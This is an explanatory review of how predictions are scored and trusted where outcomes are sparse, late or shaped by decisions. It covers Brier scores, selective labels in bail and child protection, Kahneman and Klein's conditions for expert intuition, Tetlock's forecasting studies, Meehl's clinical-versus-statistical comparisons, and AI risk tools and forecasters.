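# Expert Judgement, Statistical Prediction and Trust in AI Where Feedback Is Sparse

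## What does sparse feedback mean, and how are predictions scored?

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain for tomorrow knows by tomorrow night whether it rained. An official who removes a child from a home for fear of abuse never learns what would have happened had the child stayed. Both make predictions, but only the forecaster can check last year's predictions against what happened.

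Since the mid-twentieth century, psychologists, doctors and meteorologists have studied how this difference affects human judgement. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because courts, hospitals and public agencies use computer predictions in fields where people have had trouble learning from experience. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives where judges can consult a risk-assessment tool when deciding whom to release before trial. Whether to rely on such tools depends partly on how accurate they are and partly on whether anyone can check their accuracy.

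### Outcomes, feedback and base rates

An outcome is what happened in the case a prediction was about, such as whether it rained, the defendant came back to court, or the patient woke up. Machine-learning researchers call the recorded outcome a label. Feedback is the subset of outcomes that reach the predictor, human or machine, and that someone can use to learn or to check accuracy. Suppose an emergency doctor sends a patient home with a diagnosis of indigestion, and two days later the patient has a heart attack and goes to a different hospital. The heart attack is an outcome, but it isn't feedback if the doctor never hears about it. A sparse-feedback domain is a field where outcomes are few, come late, come only from unrepresentative cases, or change with the decisions people make.

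The base rate is how often an outcome occurs in the whole group, and a predictor who knows nothing about the particular case should start from it. In the US, the base rate of foster care placement among children investigated for possible abuse or neglect is 6.2%, according to *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024). An official would rather know how often investigated children come to further harm if they stay at home, but that rate can't be fully measured because nobody can observe what would have happened at home to the 6.2% who were placed in foster care.

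### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulates 85 rain forecasts that failed this test. It rained half the time when the forecast chance was 80% or more, and 7% of the time when the forecast chance was under 20%. The high forecasts were much too high, but rain was still more common when the forecast chance was higher. The forecasts therefore showed some discrimination, which is how well predictions separate the cases in which the event happens from those in which it does not.

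Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Anyone who had seen Brier's table could read "90%" as "50%". The US National Weather Service began attaching rain probabilities to its public forecasts nationwide in 1965, and *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reported that American forecasters could state such probabilities reliably. Poor discrimination cannot be corrected this way. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), a paper on diagnosing predictive models, gives the extreme case of a model that predicts the base rate for everyone, and so has good calibration but no discrimination. If an agency told every family under investigation that its chance of losing a child was 6.2%, it would be right on average, but the figure would not help anyone make a decision.

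Researchers often report discrimination as the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly picked case in which the event happened received a higher prediction than a randomly picked case in which it did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The Brier score takes in both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

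Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose two forecasters give a chance of rain for each of four days, and it rains only on Monday.

| Day | Outcome | Forecaster A | A's squared error | Forecaster B | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 25% | 0.5625 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 25% | 0.0625 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 25% | 0.0625 | 20% | 0.04 |
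| Thursday | 0 | 25% | 0.0625 | 10% | 0.01 |
| **Brier score (mean)** | | | **0.1875** | | **0.075** |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated over these four days, since it rained on a quarter of them, but A's forecasts do not distinguish the wet day from the dry ones. Forecaster B gave the wet day the highest probability and scores much better. Because errors are squared, however, one confident mistake could have erased B's lead. Had B said 100% for Tuesday instead of 40%, the squared error for that day would have been 1.00 instead of 0.16, and B's overall score would have risen to 0.285, much worse than A's.

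Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. His score has this property. If the real chance of rain is p and the forecaster states f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where lower is better. The first term does not depend on f, and the second is smallest when f equals p. Someone who believes 70% but says 100% to sound decisive can expect a score of 0.30, instead of the 0.21 they could expect from saying 70%.

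A Brier score means little without the event's base rate. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a paper on predicting when language models will answer correctly, gives the general rule: always predicting a base rate of q scores q(1 − q) in the long run. For an event that happens once in 1,000 cases, that is just under 0.001, and a system that gives everybody a risk of zero scores 0.001. A system can therefore get a tiny Brier score on suicide or child deaths without ever identifying anyone at risk. The useful figure is how much better a predictor scores than a constant base-rate prediction on the same cases. Brier made that comparison for ten actual rain forecasts. On the scale used above (his own numbers are twice as large, because he counted rain and no-rain separately), the forecaster scored 0.095, against 0.21 for predicting 30% every time.

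### Four defects of feedback

These calculations need outcomes, and there may be too few of them. Rosenthal and Sabuncu (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine*, name rare conditions as one reason medical AI has too little data. Nuclear warning is the extreme case, because the officers and computers that watch for incoming missiles have never had a real nuclear attack to detect. Every alarm of one so far has been false. An analyst can use those alarms to estimate how often the system reports an attack when there is none, but can't estimate from the record how often it would miss a real one.

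Outcomes may also arrive too late for anyone to learn from them. The effects of foster care on a seven-year-old show in schooling, arrests and earnings ten or fifteen years later. By then the official has probably changed jobs and the agency has rewritten its rules. Doyle (2007), in *Child Protection and Child Outcomes*, observed that researchers rarely see such long-term outcomes. Delay also harms statistical models. Rosenthal and Sabuncu point out that time lags can make a model's data obsolete, and its errors then grow on the most recent cases.

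Bail decisions produce plenty of outcomes, but they come from an unrepresentative group. A judge can learn whether a defendant would return to court or commit a new crime only by releasing them, because a jailed defendant cannot skip the hearing and has little opportunity to commit a crime outside. The judge's experience, and any model trained on the court's files, is therefore based on people who seemed safe enough to release. Liu and colleagues note that banks have the same problem, since they never see whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Such records are called selective labels.

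A record that looks complete can still mislead if the decision changed the outcome. Liu and colleagues contrast two cases. A person deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain, because carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how the patient would fare with it and without it, but will only ever see one of those outcomes.

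A prediction of death after cardiac arrest can help cause the death. Many patients remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts, and if the doctors expect no recovery, they may withdraw life support after talking to the family. The patient then dies, and the file contains a death that matches the prediction. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 specialists to review 1,431 deaths at one centre, most of them after withdrawal of life support and the rest from organ failure or a further arrest. For each patient, the specialists estimated the chance of waking and leaving hospital alive had treatment continued. The median estimate was under 1%, but at least one specialist put the chance at 1% or higher in 913 cases, and every reviewer did in 227. The specialists knew that the patients had died, and their opinions cannot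 establish how many would have lived, but they make it hard to treat all 1,431 deaths as predictions that came true.

The table below sorts eight domains by the four defects. The entries describe the ordinary case, and some are matters of degree.

| Domain | Too few outcomes? | Late? | Unrepresentative cases? | Changed by the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's rain | No | No | No | No |
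| Chess | No | No, within hours | No | Yes, but players can replay the position |
| Bail | No | Months | Yes, released defendants only | Yes, jail prevents the outcome |
| Child protection | Yes, for the gravest harm | Often years | Yes, children left at home | Yes |
| Cardiac-arrest prognosis | Few at any one hospital | Up to a year | Yes, patients kept on treatment | Yes, withdrawal brings death |
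| Suicide | Yes | Often months or years | Partly | Yes, if care prevents it |
| Nuclear warning | Yes, no real attack so far | No, minutes | Yes, false alarms only | Yes, a response could start a war |
| Long-range politics | Yes, few comparable cases | Years or decades | Partly | Often, when governments act on the forecast |

More data fixes scarce feedback but does much less for feedback's other defects. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) call a setting kind when its feedback is accurate and plentiful, and wicked when feedback is poor, misleading or missing. They warn that larger samples may not help if the cases people learn from differ systematically from the cases they must judge. For example, a million more bail decisions by the same judges, on the same principles, would provide no more evidence of how the defendants those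 judges always detain would behave if released.

### Two kinds of AI predictor

One kind of AI in these fields is a model trained to predict a single outcome. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania has used since 2016, helps staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), developers searched nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with 800 pieces of administrative data, for the features that best predicted what happened to the child next. The first version predicted both a new referral and removal from the home. Later versions dropped the new referral, which need not mean serious abuse, and estimate only the probability that a judge will order removal within two years. The tool converts this probability into a score from 1 to 20. Any flaw in the recorded outcomes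 carries over into the model's predictions. Here the outcome is an official decision, which may not reflect the real danger to the child.

The other kind is a general language model, the technology behind chatbots, used for forecasting. It doesn't need a table of past cases of the event. It takes a question in words, such as "Will this government fall before June?", searches for news and statistics, looks for comparable events, weighs the considerations on either side and produces a probability. The best of these systems matched top human forecasters in 2026. They will also produce a probability for a question on which nobody has ever collected an outcome, and it will look the same as one backed by a long record of outcomes. Liu and colleagues argue that institutions face much the same problems in acting on predictions, whichever method produced them.

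### Trust, trustworthiness and evidence

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a predictor. A predictor is trustworthy when people have good reason to rely on it. In October 2026 the US National Hurricane Center kept its forecasts for Hurricane Isaias close to those of an AI model from Google DeepMind, although many physics-based models predicted a weaker storm on a different track. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* traces the forecasters' confidence largely to experience with the model, which a year earlier had helped them foresee Hurricane Melissa's sudden strengthening almost three days before it reached Jamaica. The model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as older models' two-day ones, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Nobody can fully explain why it is right,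 which the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy admits makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable" in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). They still have good reason to rely on it, because storms come often enough to check its forecasts, and the forecasts don't affect where a storm goes.

People can also trust a tool more than the evidence justifies. Many hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Liu and colleagues recount that when outside researchers tested the model, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. In Allegheny County, interviewers found that call screeners did not know which data went into the risk score or how the tool weighed them, and some felt under pressure to follow it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites research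 in which screeners using the tool investigated more of the high-scoring reports and fewer of the low-scoring ones, with smaller gaps between Black and white children. But the county is assessing its own tool, and following the score more closely is an improvement only if the score is sound. A randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals in another county gives firmer support for tools of this type. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) found that giving supervisors a risk score reduced later reports of maltreatment.

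A predictor's record may also fail to show how accurate it is. A doctor or a computer program might predict that 100 patients in a coma will die. If the hospital then withdraws life support from all of them and they all die, its records will be the same whether none could have recovered, which would make every prediction correct, or ten could have, which would make ten predictions wrong. A system may therefore be accurate without anyone being able to show it, because the people deciding whether to use it have only these records.

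Better evidence requires following patients whose treatment continued. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after the arrest and stayed on life support for the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had a good outcome. Every patient with two or more unfavourable test results in the first fortnight had a poor outcome. This supports the tests, although the group is small and the researchers do not rule out that pessimism affected some of the results. The hospitals enrolled the patients between 2014 and 2017, and the researchers published the results in July 2026.

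## When does experience give experts reliable intuition?

When nobody has scored an expert's predictions, people tend to rely on the expert's experience, such as a neurologist's hundreds of coma cases or a judge's twenty years of setting bail. Psychologists long disagreed about how much to trust such experience. Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgements impressed him, while Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which intuitive judgement was often wrong. After several years of looking for the source of their disagreement, they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) that they agreed on most of the issues that matter, including when to trust an expert's intuition.

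### Intuition as recognition

Modern research on expertise began with chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked masters to think aloud while choosing a move. They quickly came up with a few very good moves, while novices considered more moves with less idea of which were promising. William Chase and Herbert Simon later showed players a chessboard briefly and asked them to recall the position (described in Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, 2015). Masters remembered more than novices when the position could have come from a real game, but not when the pieces were placed at random. So their memories were better only for familiar patterns. Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 of these patterns.

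Simon concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation calls up information from memory, and that information contains the answer. In the same way, a small child who sees a dog knows that it isn't a cat, without being able to say how.

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) found much the same thing at fires. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, they interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They picked out 156 points at which the officer could have done something else, and expected to hear how the officers had chosen between the options. At 127 of these, the officer had recognised a familiar type of situation and responded accordingly. Many officers did not feel that they had made a decision. At a chemical plant, for example, one commander used water to cool storage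 tanks that might explode, watched the steam and heat waves coming off them, and changed to foam when they looked cool enough. A novice might have started with foam, the usual choice for a chemical fire, or used both at once and diluted the foam.

Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making. The commander recognises the situation, thinks of one plausible action and imagines carrying it out. If it seems to work, he does it. If it has a flaw, he adapts it, and he turns to the next most plausible action only if he can't. Failing to recognise a situation can also be useful. One officer pulled his crew out of a house shortly before the floor collapsed, apparently because the heat and the quiet did not fit the fire he thought he was fighting.

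The interviews are good evidence of how commanders make decisions, but not of how good those decisions are. Klein and his colleagues relied on the officers' memories, sometimes had to suggest the options to them, and did not set out to study whether the decisions were correct. They came across errors of judgement in some incidents.

Nurses' intuitions about infections in newborns can be checked against blood tests. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* describes a study by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter of 22 experienced nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, who had worked for 13 years on average. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. The interviewers asked them about particular cases and compiled a list of the signs they used. Some were new to the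 medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the list, and it became the basis of a training course. Interviews about particular cases do not show how often the nurses raised false alarms. But nurses who suspect an infection soon see a test result, so over 13 years they get a great deal of feedback.

### The illusion of validity

In 1955, Kahneman was serving in a psychological research unit of the Israeli army, where he used field tests and an interview to assess candidates for officer training. He felt that he came to know each candidate and could predict how well the man would do in training and eventually in combat. Statistics from the officer school later showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident about the next candidate. He called this unjustified confidence the illusion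 of validity.

Kahneman and Klein explain the illusion by how people answer questions when they lack the skill to do so. Suppose someone is told that Julie, a graduating university student, could read fluently at four, and is asked to guess her grades. Most people immediately think of grades as impressive as her early reading. But early reading only weakly predicts university grades, so the best guess is much closer to the average. People have instead judged how precocious Julie was, which is an easier question, and their answer feels the same to them as one based on real knowledge.

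People's confidence in a judgement depends largely on whether the information fits together, and much less on its quality. For example, an officer candidate who speaks firmly in an interview and takes charge in a field test makes a consistent impression. But both behaviours may reflect the same self-assurance, and may have little to do with leading soldiers under fire. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% confident of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

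Colleagues' opinions are a doubtful substitute for observed outcomes. Research in Klein's tradition often identifies experts by asking others in the profession, which works reasonably well for fire captains because their colleagues can see how far the fire spread. Where outcomes are hidden, colleagues have little to judge by beyond manner and reputation. Waters and Gobet, in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, use the term "respect experts" for people whose standing rests on such peer evaluation. Larrick and Feiler's example is an astrologer who reasons consistently and eloquently about the stars but predicts no better than anyone else.

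### Validity and the chance to learn

Kahneman and Klein advise judging an expert's intuition by the environment in which the expert learned, and ignoring how sure the expert feels. That environment must have sufficient validity, meaning stable relationships between identifiable cues and later events. The expert must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. A burning building very probably gives some sign before it collapses, but there is probably no public sign of where a share price will go next, because traders would already have acted on it and moved the price.

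Validity does not require certainty. A good poker player loses many hands, but can still learn which bets pay off over time.

Feedback is useless without validity, as Waters and Gobet show with the roulette wheel. A gambler sees where the ball lands within seconds of every spin and can practise for years, but a fair wheel has no pattern to learn. Some gamblers still believe they have found one. Algorithms have the same limit because they cannot learn a relationship that does not exist.

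Even in a high-validity environment, people need a chance to learn before their intuition becomes reliable. One of the fires in Klein's study, at an oil pumping station, burned for almost a week. The physics was the same as at any other fire, but the local firefighters had never dealt with anything like it. They weighed options or invented them at 12 of 22 decision points, compared with 17 of 134 in the other incidents, and eventually brought in consultants. They also had more time and decided in groups, which may account for part of the difference.

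Meeting both conditions may still not be enough. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn but still gave too much weight to a player's looks. One possible reason is that scouts see most of the later careers of players signed by a club, but little of what rejected players could have done.

Waters and Gobet distinguish between how predictable a task is and how good the feedback on it is. This matters for improving expert judgement because an organisation can often improve the feedback but cannot make the task more predictable. For example, a hospital could tell its emergency doctors which of the patients they sent home later turned up elsewhere with a heart attack. Such feedback would do little to help a doctor predict something that has no early signs.

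### Which professions have expertise?

The psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence profession by profession. He argued in *Competence in experts* (1992) that researchers disagreed about expertise partly because they had studied different kinds of work. Those who studied clinical psychologists tended to find incompetence, while those who studied physicists tended to find skill. Kahneman and Klein summarise his lists as follows.

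| Shanteau's finding | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good performance | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor performance | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
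| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Predictable outcomes, experience and good feedback were among the features that separated the successful professions from the others. Shanteau also noticed that experts do better with static things, such as soil, than with things that change. Most of the poor performers were predicting what people would do. Several, including judges who set bail and psychiatrists who assess suicide risk, work in or near domains where feedback is sparse.

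Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) dispute the lists in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, where they say that intelligence analysis and legal reasoning arguably include important tasks that meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. But their study measured agreement, not whether experts' intuitions are accurate. They asked experts to grade AI answers about the news, and found that the experts mostly agreed with each other and that an automated judge could reproduce their grades. Such agreement is useful, but it doesn't show that the experts are right, since a panel of stockbrokers could agree on a share and all be wrong.

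The disagreement is easier to settle by looking at tasks instead of whole professions. Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for professionals to be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Financial analysts may know whether a company's products will sell but not whether its shares are underpriced. Waters and Gobet point out that a psychotherapist sees at once how a patient reacts to a remark, but is unlikely to find out whether a prediction of the patient's long-term progress was right.

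Skill does not transfer easily between tasks, even when their logic is identical. In *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016) gave experts a problem with the same logical structure as one they handled well, but without the familiar setting. The experts did much worse. They had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked in one context without grasping the principle behind them.

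Professionals and the people who rely on them both find it hard to see where the professionals' expertise ends. An emergency doctor learns within minutes whether an attempt to restart a heart has worked. The same doctor may then have to predict whether the patient will ever wake, and feedback on that prediction comes months later or never. The family hears both judgements from the same experienced person and has no obvious reason to trust one less than the other.

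### Kind and wicked environments

Misleading feedback can make people confidently wrong, where missing feedback would only leave them ignorant. In 2001 Robin Hogarth illustrated this with a story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. A physician in early twentieth-century New York was known for recognising typhoid fever early. He believed he could detect the disease from the tongue, so he felt patients' tongues on his ward rounds and predicted typhoid in some of them. His predictions were always right because he did not wash his hands between patients and was giving them the disease.

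This physician got fast, plentiful and unambiguous feedback, and his predictions would have earned an excellent Brier score. But his hands were spreading the disease as he examined patients' tongues, and he mistook the resulting cases for evidence that he could predict it from the tongue. Each new case made him more confident. Hogarth called environments with such misleading feedback "wicked".

Hogarth and colleagues later made the distinction between kind and wicked environments more exact by comparing the cases a person learned from (L) with the target cases the person must now judge (T). They describe six ways in which L and T can match or fail to match, using the example of a personnel manager who selects staff with a test and learns from how they perform.

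| L compared with T | What happens to the manager | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Test scores predict performance perfectly | Kind |
| The same apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly | Kind |
| L lacks some of the cases in T | Low scorers never get the job, so the manager never sees how they would perform | Wicked |
| L includes cases that T no longer contains | The best candidates have stopped applying, and the manager doesn't know | Wicked |
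| L and T overlap only in part, for systematic reasons | New staff get special mentoring, which makes the test look better than it is | Wicked |
| Nothing in common | The manager judges by physical appearance, which has no bearing on performance | Wicked |

Bail belongs in the third row, because judges learn only from defendants they released. The typhoid physician and a doctor who withdraws life support after predicting death both belong in the fifth, because their own actions produce the outcomes they learn from. The classification is more general than Hogarth's original idea, because L and T can differ even when all the feedback is accurate. For example, a social worker might learn a great deal from careful records in one county and then move to another where families have quite different problems.

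With enough random error, predictions in the kind environment in the second row can be worse than in some wicked environments. But people in a wicked environment face an extra difficulty, because they usually assume that future cases will resemble those they have seen. Hogarth and colleagues add that it isn't clear how even a manager who knew about the missing low scorers should correct for them.

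Their remedy is to build kind environments artificially. In experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, people watched a simulated process produce one outcome after another, then gave quite accurate answers to probability questions that people typically get wrong. This works when the simulation's designer already knows the right probabilities. That is a reasonable assumption for a flight simulator or a statistics problem, but nobody can yet program the true chance that a particular child will come to harm at home.

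### Tetlock's political experts

In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing people who analysed politics and economics for a living but rarely had to answer for their predictions. He asked them for forecasts precise enough to score. The 284 experts had more than 12 years' experience on average. Each question had three possible outcomes, as Collins describes in *Expert Political judgment*. One question might be whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position, and another whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely they thought each was. The project ran for almost twenty years and collected about 28,000 predictions, according to Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*. Other accounts give 82,361 probabilities, which is consistent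 because each prediction contained three.

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that the average forecaster barely beat chance. According to a summary by the investment-research site CXO Advisory, specialists did about as well as "dilettantes" (professionals forecasting outside their own field) and better than undergraduates. They beat or tied some of the statistical formulas but lost badly to the better ones, and they overestimated the chance of rare events and of change in general. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) reports that a small group did somewhat better than chance. Tetlock called them foxes, who know many things, in contrast to hedgehogs, who know one big thing.

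Kahneman and Klein argued from this study that if experts consistently fail to outdo newspaper readers, the fault must lie with the environment. They concluded that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible" and put it in the same zero-validity class as predicting the price of a single share. They argued that the twentieth century would surely have gone differently if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can say how.

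Tetlock's results do not quite show that political forecasting has zero validity. His dilettantes were sophisticated professionals, so he found that specialising added little to a good general knowledge of the world. Undergraduates did worse than both the specialists and the dilettantes. The formulas are stronger evidence against zero validity. The more informative ones did better than the crude ones, which suggests that past data contained some real information about the future. Beating the experts would not be enough to show this, because the experts predicted change so readily that a formula might beat them just by stating base rates. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, similarly reads the book as showing that the experts were bad, other people were worse, and forecasting was not pointless. The thought experiment about the dictators shows that some large events are unpredictable,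 but it does not show how many.

### What the forecasting tournaments changed

Later tournaments showed that some people are consistently better than others at short-range forecasting. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, ran a competition in which teams estimated the probability of political and economic events, most of which would be decided within about a year. Tetlock helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited and scored thousands of volunteers and called the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". As a group, the superforecasters stayed far ahead the following year, which luck alone would not explain. Training and teamwork also improved accuracy, as Kokotajlo reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019).

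These forecasters were volunteers, and the organisers identified them by scoring their forecasts rather than by reputation. Well-known experts have little reason to take such a test. Tetlock and Gardner, in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, observe that a famous pundit competing against ordinary people can at best meet expectations, and has a good chance of losing. Scoring also partly answers an old objection that a unique event, such as a particular election, cannot have a probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace this objection to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. Scorers can check whether a forecaster is well calibrated over many such events without settling what the probability of a single one means.

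The tournaments fit Kahneman and Klein's two conditions quite well. Events a few months away are regular enough to predict to some degree, and the organisers supplied the quick, clear feedback that political analysts seldom get at work. But superforecasters worked out their probabilities deliberately and revised them as news came in, rather than relying on instant recognition as fire commanders do.

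Long-range forecasting is harder to judge because most old forecasts can't be scored. *How feasible is long range forecasting* notes that they were often too vague to check and rarely included probabilities. The few that can be tested are evidence against calling long-range forecasting impossible. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

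Kahneman and Klein's claims about intuition are better supported than their claims about predictability. Some political questions may be partly predictable decades ahead, but nobody can learn to answer them the way nurses learned to recognise infection. A forecaster who made her first 25-year prediction at 30 would be 55 when she found out whether it was right.

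## Why do formulas usually match or beat experts, and what do they need?

In 1955, while Kahneman was assessing officer candidates, he read *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) by the American psychologist Paul Meehl, which helped him make sense of his failed predictions. The book reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals with simple formulas at predicting outcomes such as students' grades or prisoners' behaviour on parole. The formulas did at least as well in every study, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. If professionals can't learn to predict well where feedback is sparse, perhaps a formula could do it for them, but that depends on why formulas match or beat professionals.

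### Meehl's question

Meehl compared clinical judgement, in which a person of any profession combines the facts of a case in their head, with statistical prediction, which combines them by a fixed rule based on past cases. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) asks which method predicts more accurately, given a small set of possible outcomes and a fixed body of information about each case.

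Meehl's comparison applies to questions with few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will offend again if released. He thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions, such as what is troubling a patient. The expert and the formula must have the same information, because he was comparing ways of combining facts. A formula can use a psychiatrist's impression that a patient seems withdrawn just as it can use age or a test score. The winner is whichever does better on average over many cases.

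Some psychologists objected that averages don't apply to individuals. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from such a home need not have an 80% chance of doing so, because the causes lie in his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill pointed out ten years later that this reasoning would also make clinical experience useless, since a doctor could learn nothing from one unique patient about the next. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette once and can choose between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five. The odds would still matter to him even though he would play only once.

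### Eighty years of comparisons

The oldest comparison comes from parole decisions. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about Illinois prisoners, such as age, offence and whether they had ever held a job. He gave each man one point for every fact that experts considered favourable. Recht reports that one of the 68 men with 16 points or more offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

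Prison psychiatrists had also made predictions, and accounts of their accuracy differ. Grove and Meehl describe three psychiatrists and 3,000 parolees, and say the psychiatrists were slightly better than the points at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure. Recht describes two psychiatrists and 1,000 men, and by his figures one of them predicted failure as well as the points did. But the psychiatrists left many cases undecided, while Burgess's method made a prediction for everyone.

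Other early formulas were just as crude. In 1941, Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions, and Wittman chose the weights by judgement after reading earlier studies. According to Grove and Meehl's figures, the scale predicted the correct one of five outcome categories for about 81% of 343 patients, while the psychiatric staff did so for about 45%. The staff also helped judge the outcomes, which probably made their predictions look more accurate than they were.

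Researchers later pooled such studies. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covered 136 of them, on subjects from throat infections to suicide attempts, and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. A study counted as a win only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60% of predictions right against 50%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 56 years of research on predictions by mental health practitioners. In its most rigorous set of studies, statistical methods were 13% more accurate.

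| Review | Comparisons | Formula better | About equal | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues | 136 | 63 (46%) | 65 (48%) | 8 (6%) |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

Ties are common, so "formulas match or beat experts" is a fairer summary than "formulas beat experts". A tie is often still a reason to use the formula, which is usually cheaper to run. In most of the studies, the experts saw everything that went into the formula and more. No study in Grove's review gave the formula more information than the experts. Grove and Meehl looked for a type of task or clinician that would explain the eight cases in which experts did better, but found none. Training and experience made almost no difference. Clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person.

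Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, found the same pattern in hiring and university admissions. Formulas' predictions of job performance correlated at 0.44 with later ratings, compared with 0.28 for predictions by experts who knew the job and the organisation. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. The gap was smaller for some outcomes. For academic success other than grades, such as completing a degree, the correlations were 0.47 for formulas and 0.46 for experts. The review drew on only 17 studies.

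In medical diagnosis, prediction rules have rarely done better than doctors' own judgement, though there have been fewer comparisons in this field.

In all these studies, researchers could compare formulas with experts only where they had outcomes to count, which limits what the studies can show about domains with sparse feedback. The reviews include some rare and serious outcomes, such as suicide attempts, but they can't compare formulas with experts at predicting nuclear attack.

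### Why the group rate is hard to beat

Recht argues that the formulas' success follows almost automatically from Meehl's rules. Suppose a parole board records only each prisoner's age group and number of previous offences. All prisoners under 25 with two previous offences then look identical in the data, so any rule using those data must give them the same prediction. If a fraction q of them reoffends and the rule predicts p for each, their average Brier score is

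q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

As with the rain forecasts, the score is lowest when the prediction equals the true rate, so the best prediction for everyone in the group is the group's rate of reoffending. The same is true of every other group, so a rule that gives each group its own rate gets the best possible average score. With other scoring methods, the best prediction may be different, but it will still depend only on the group's rate and the scoring method. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of metric determines the best prediction.

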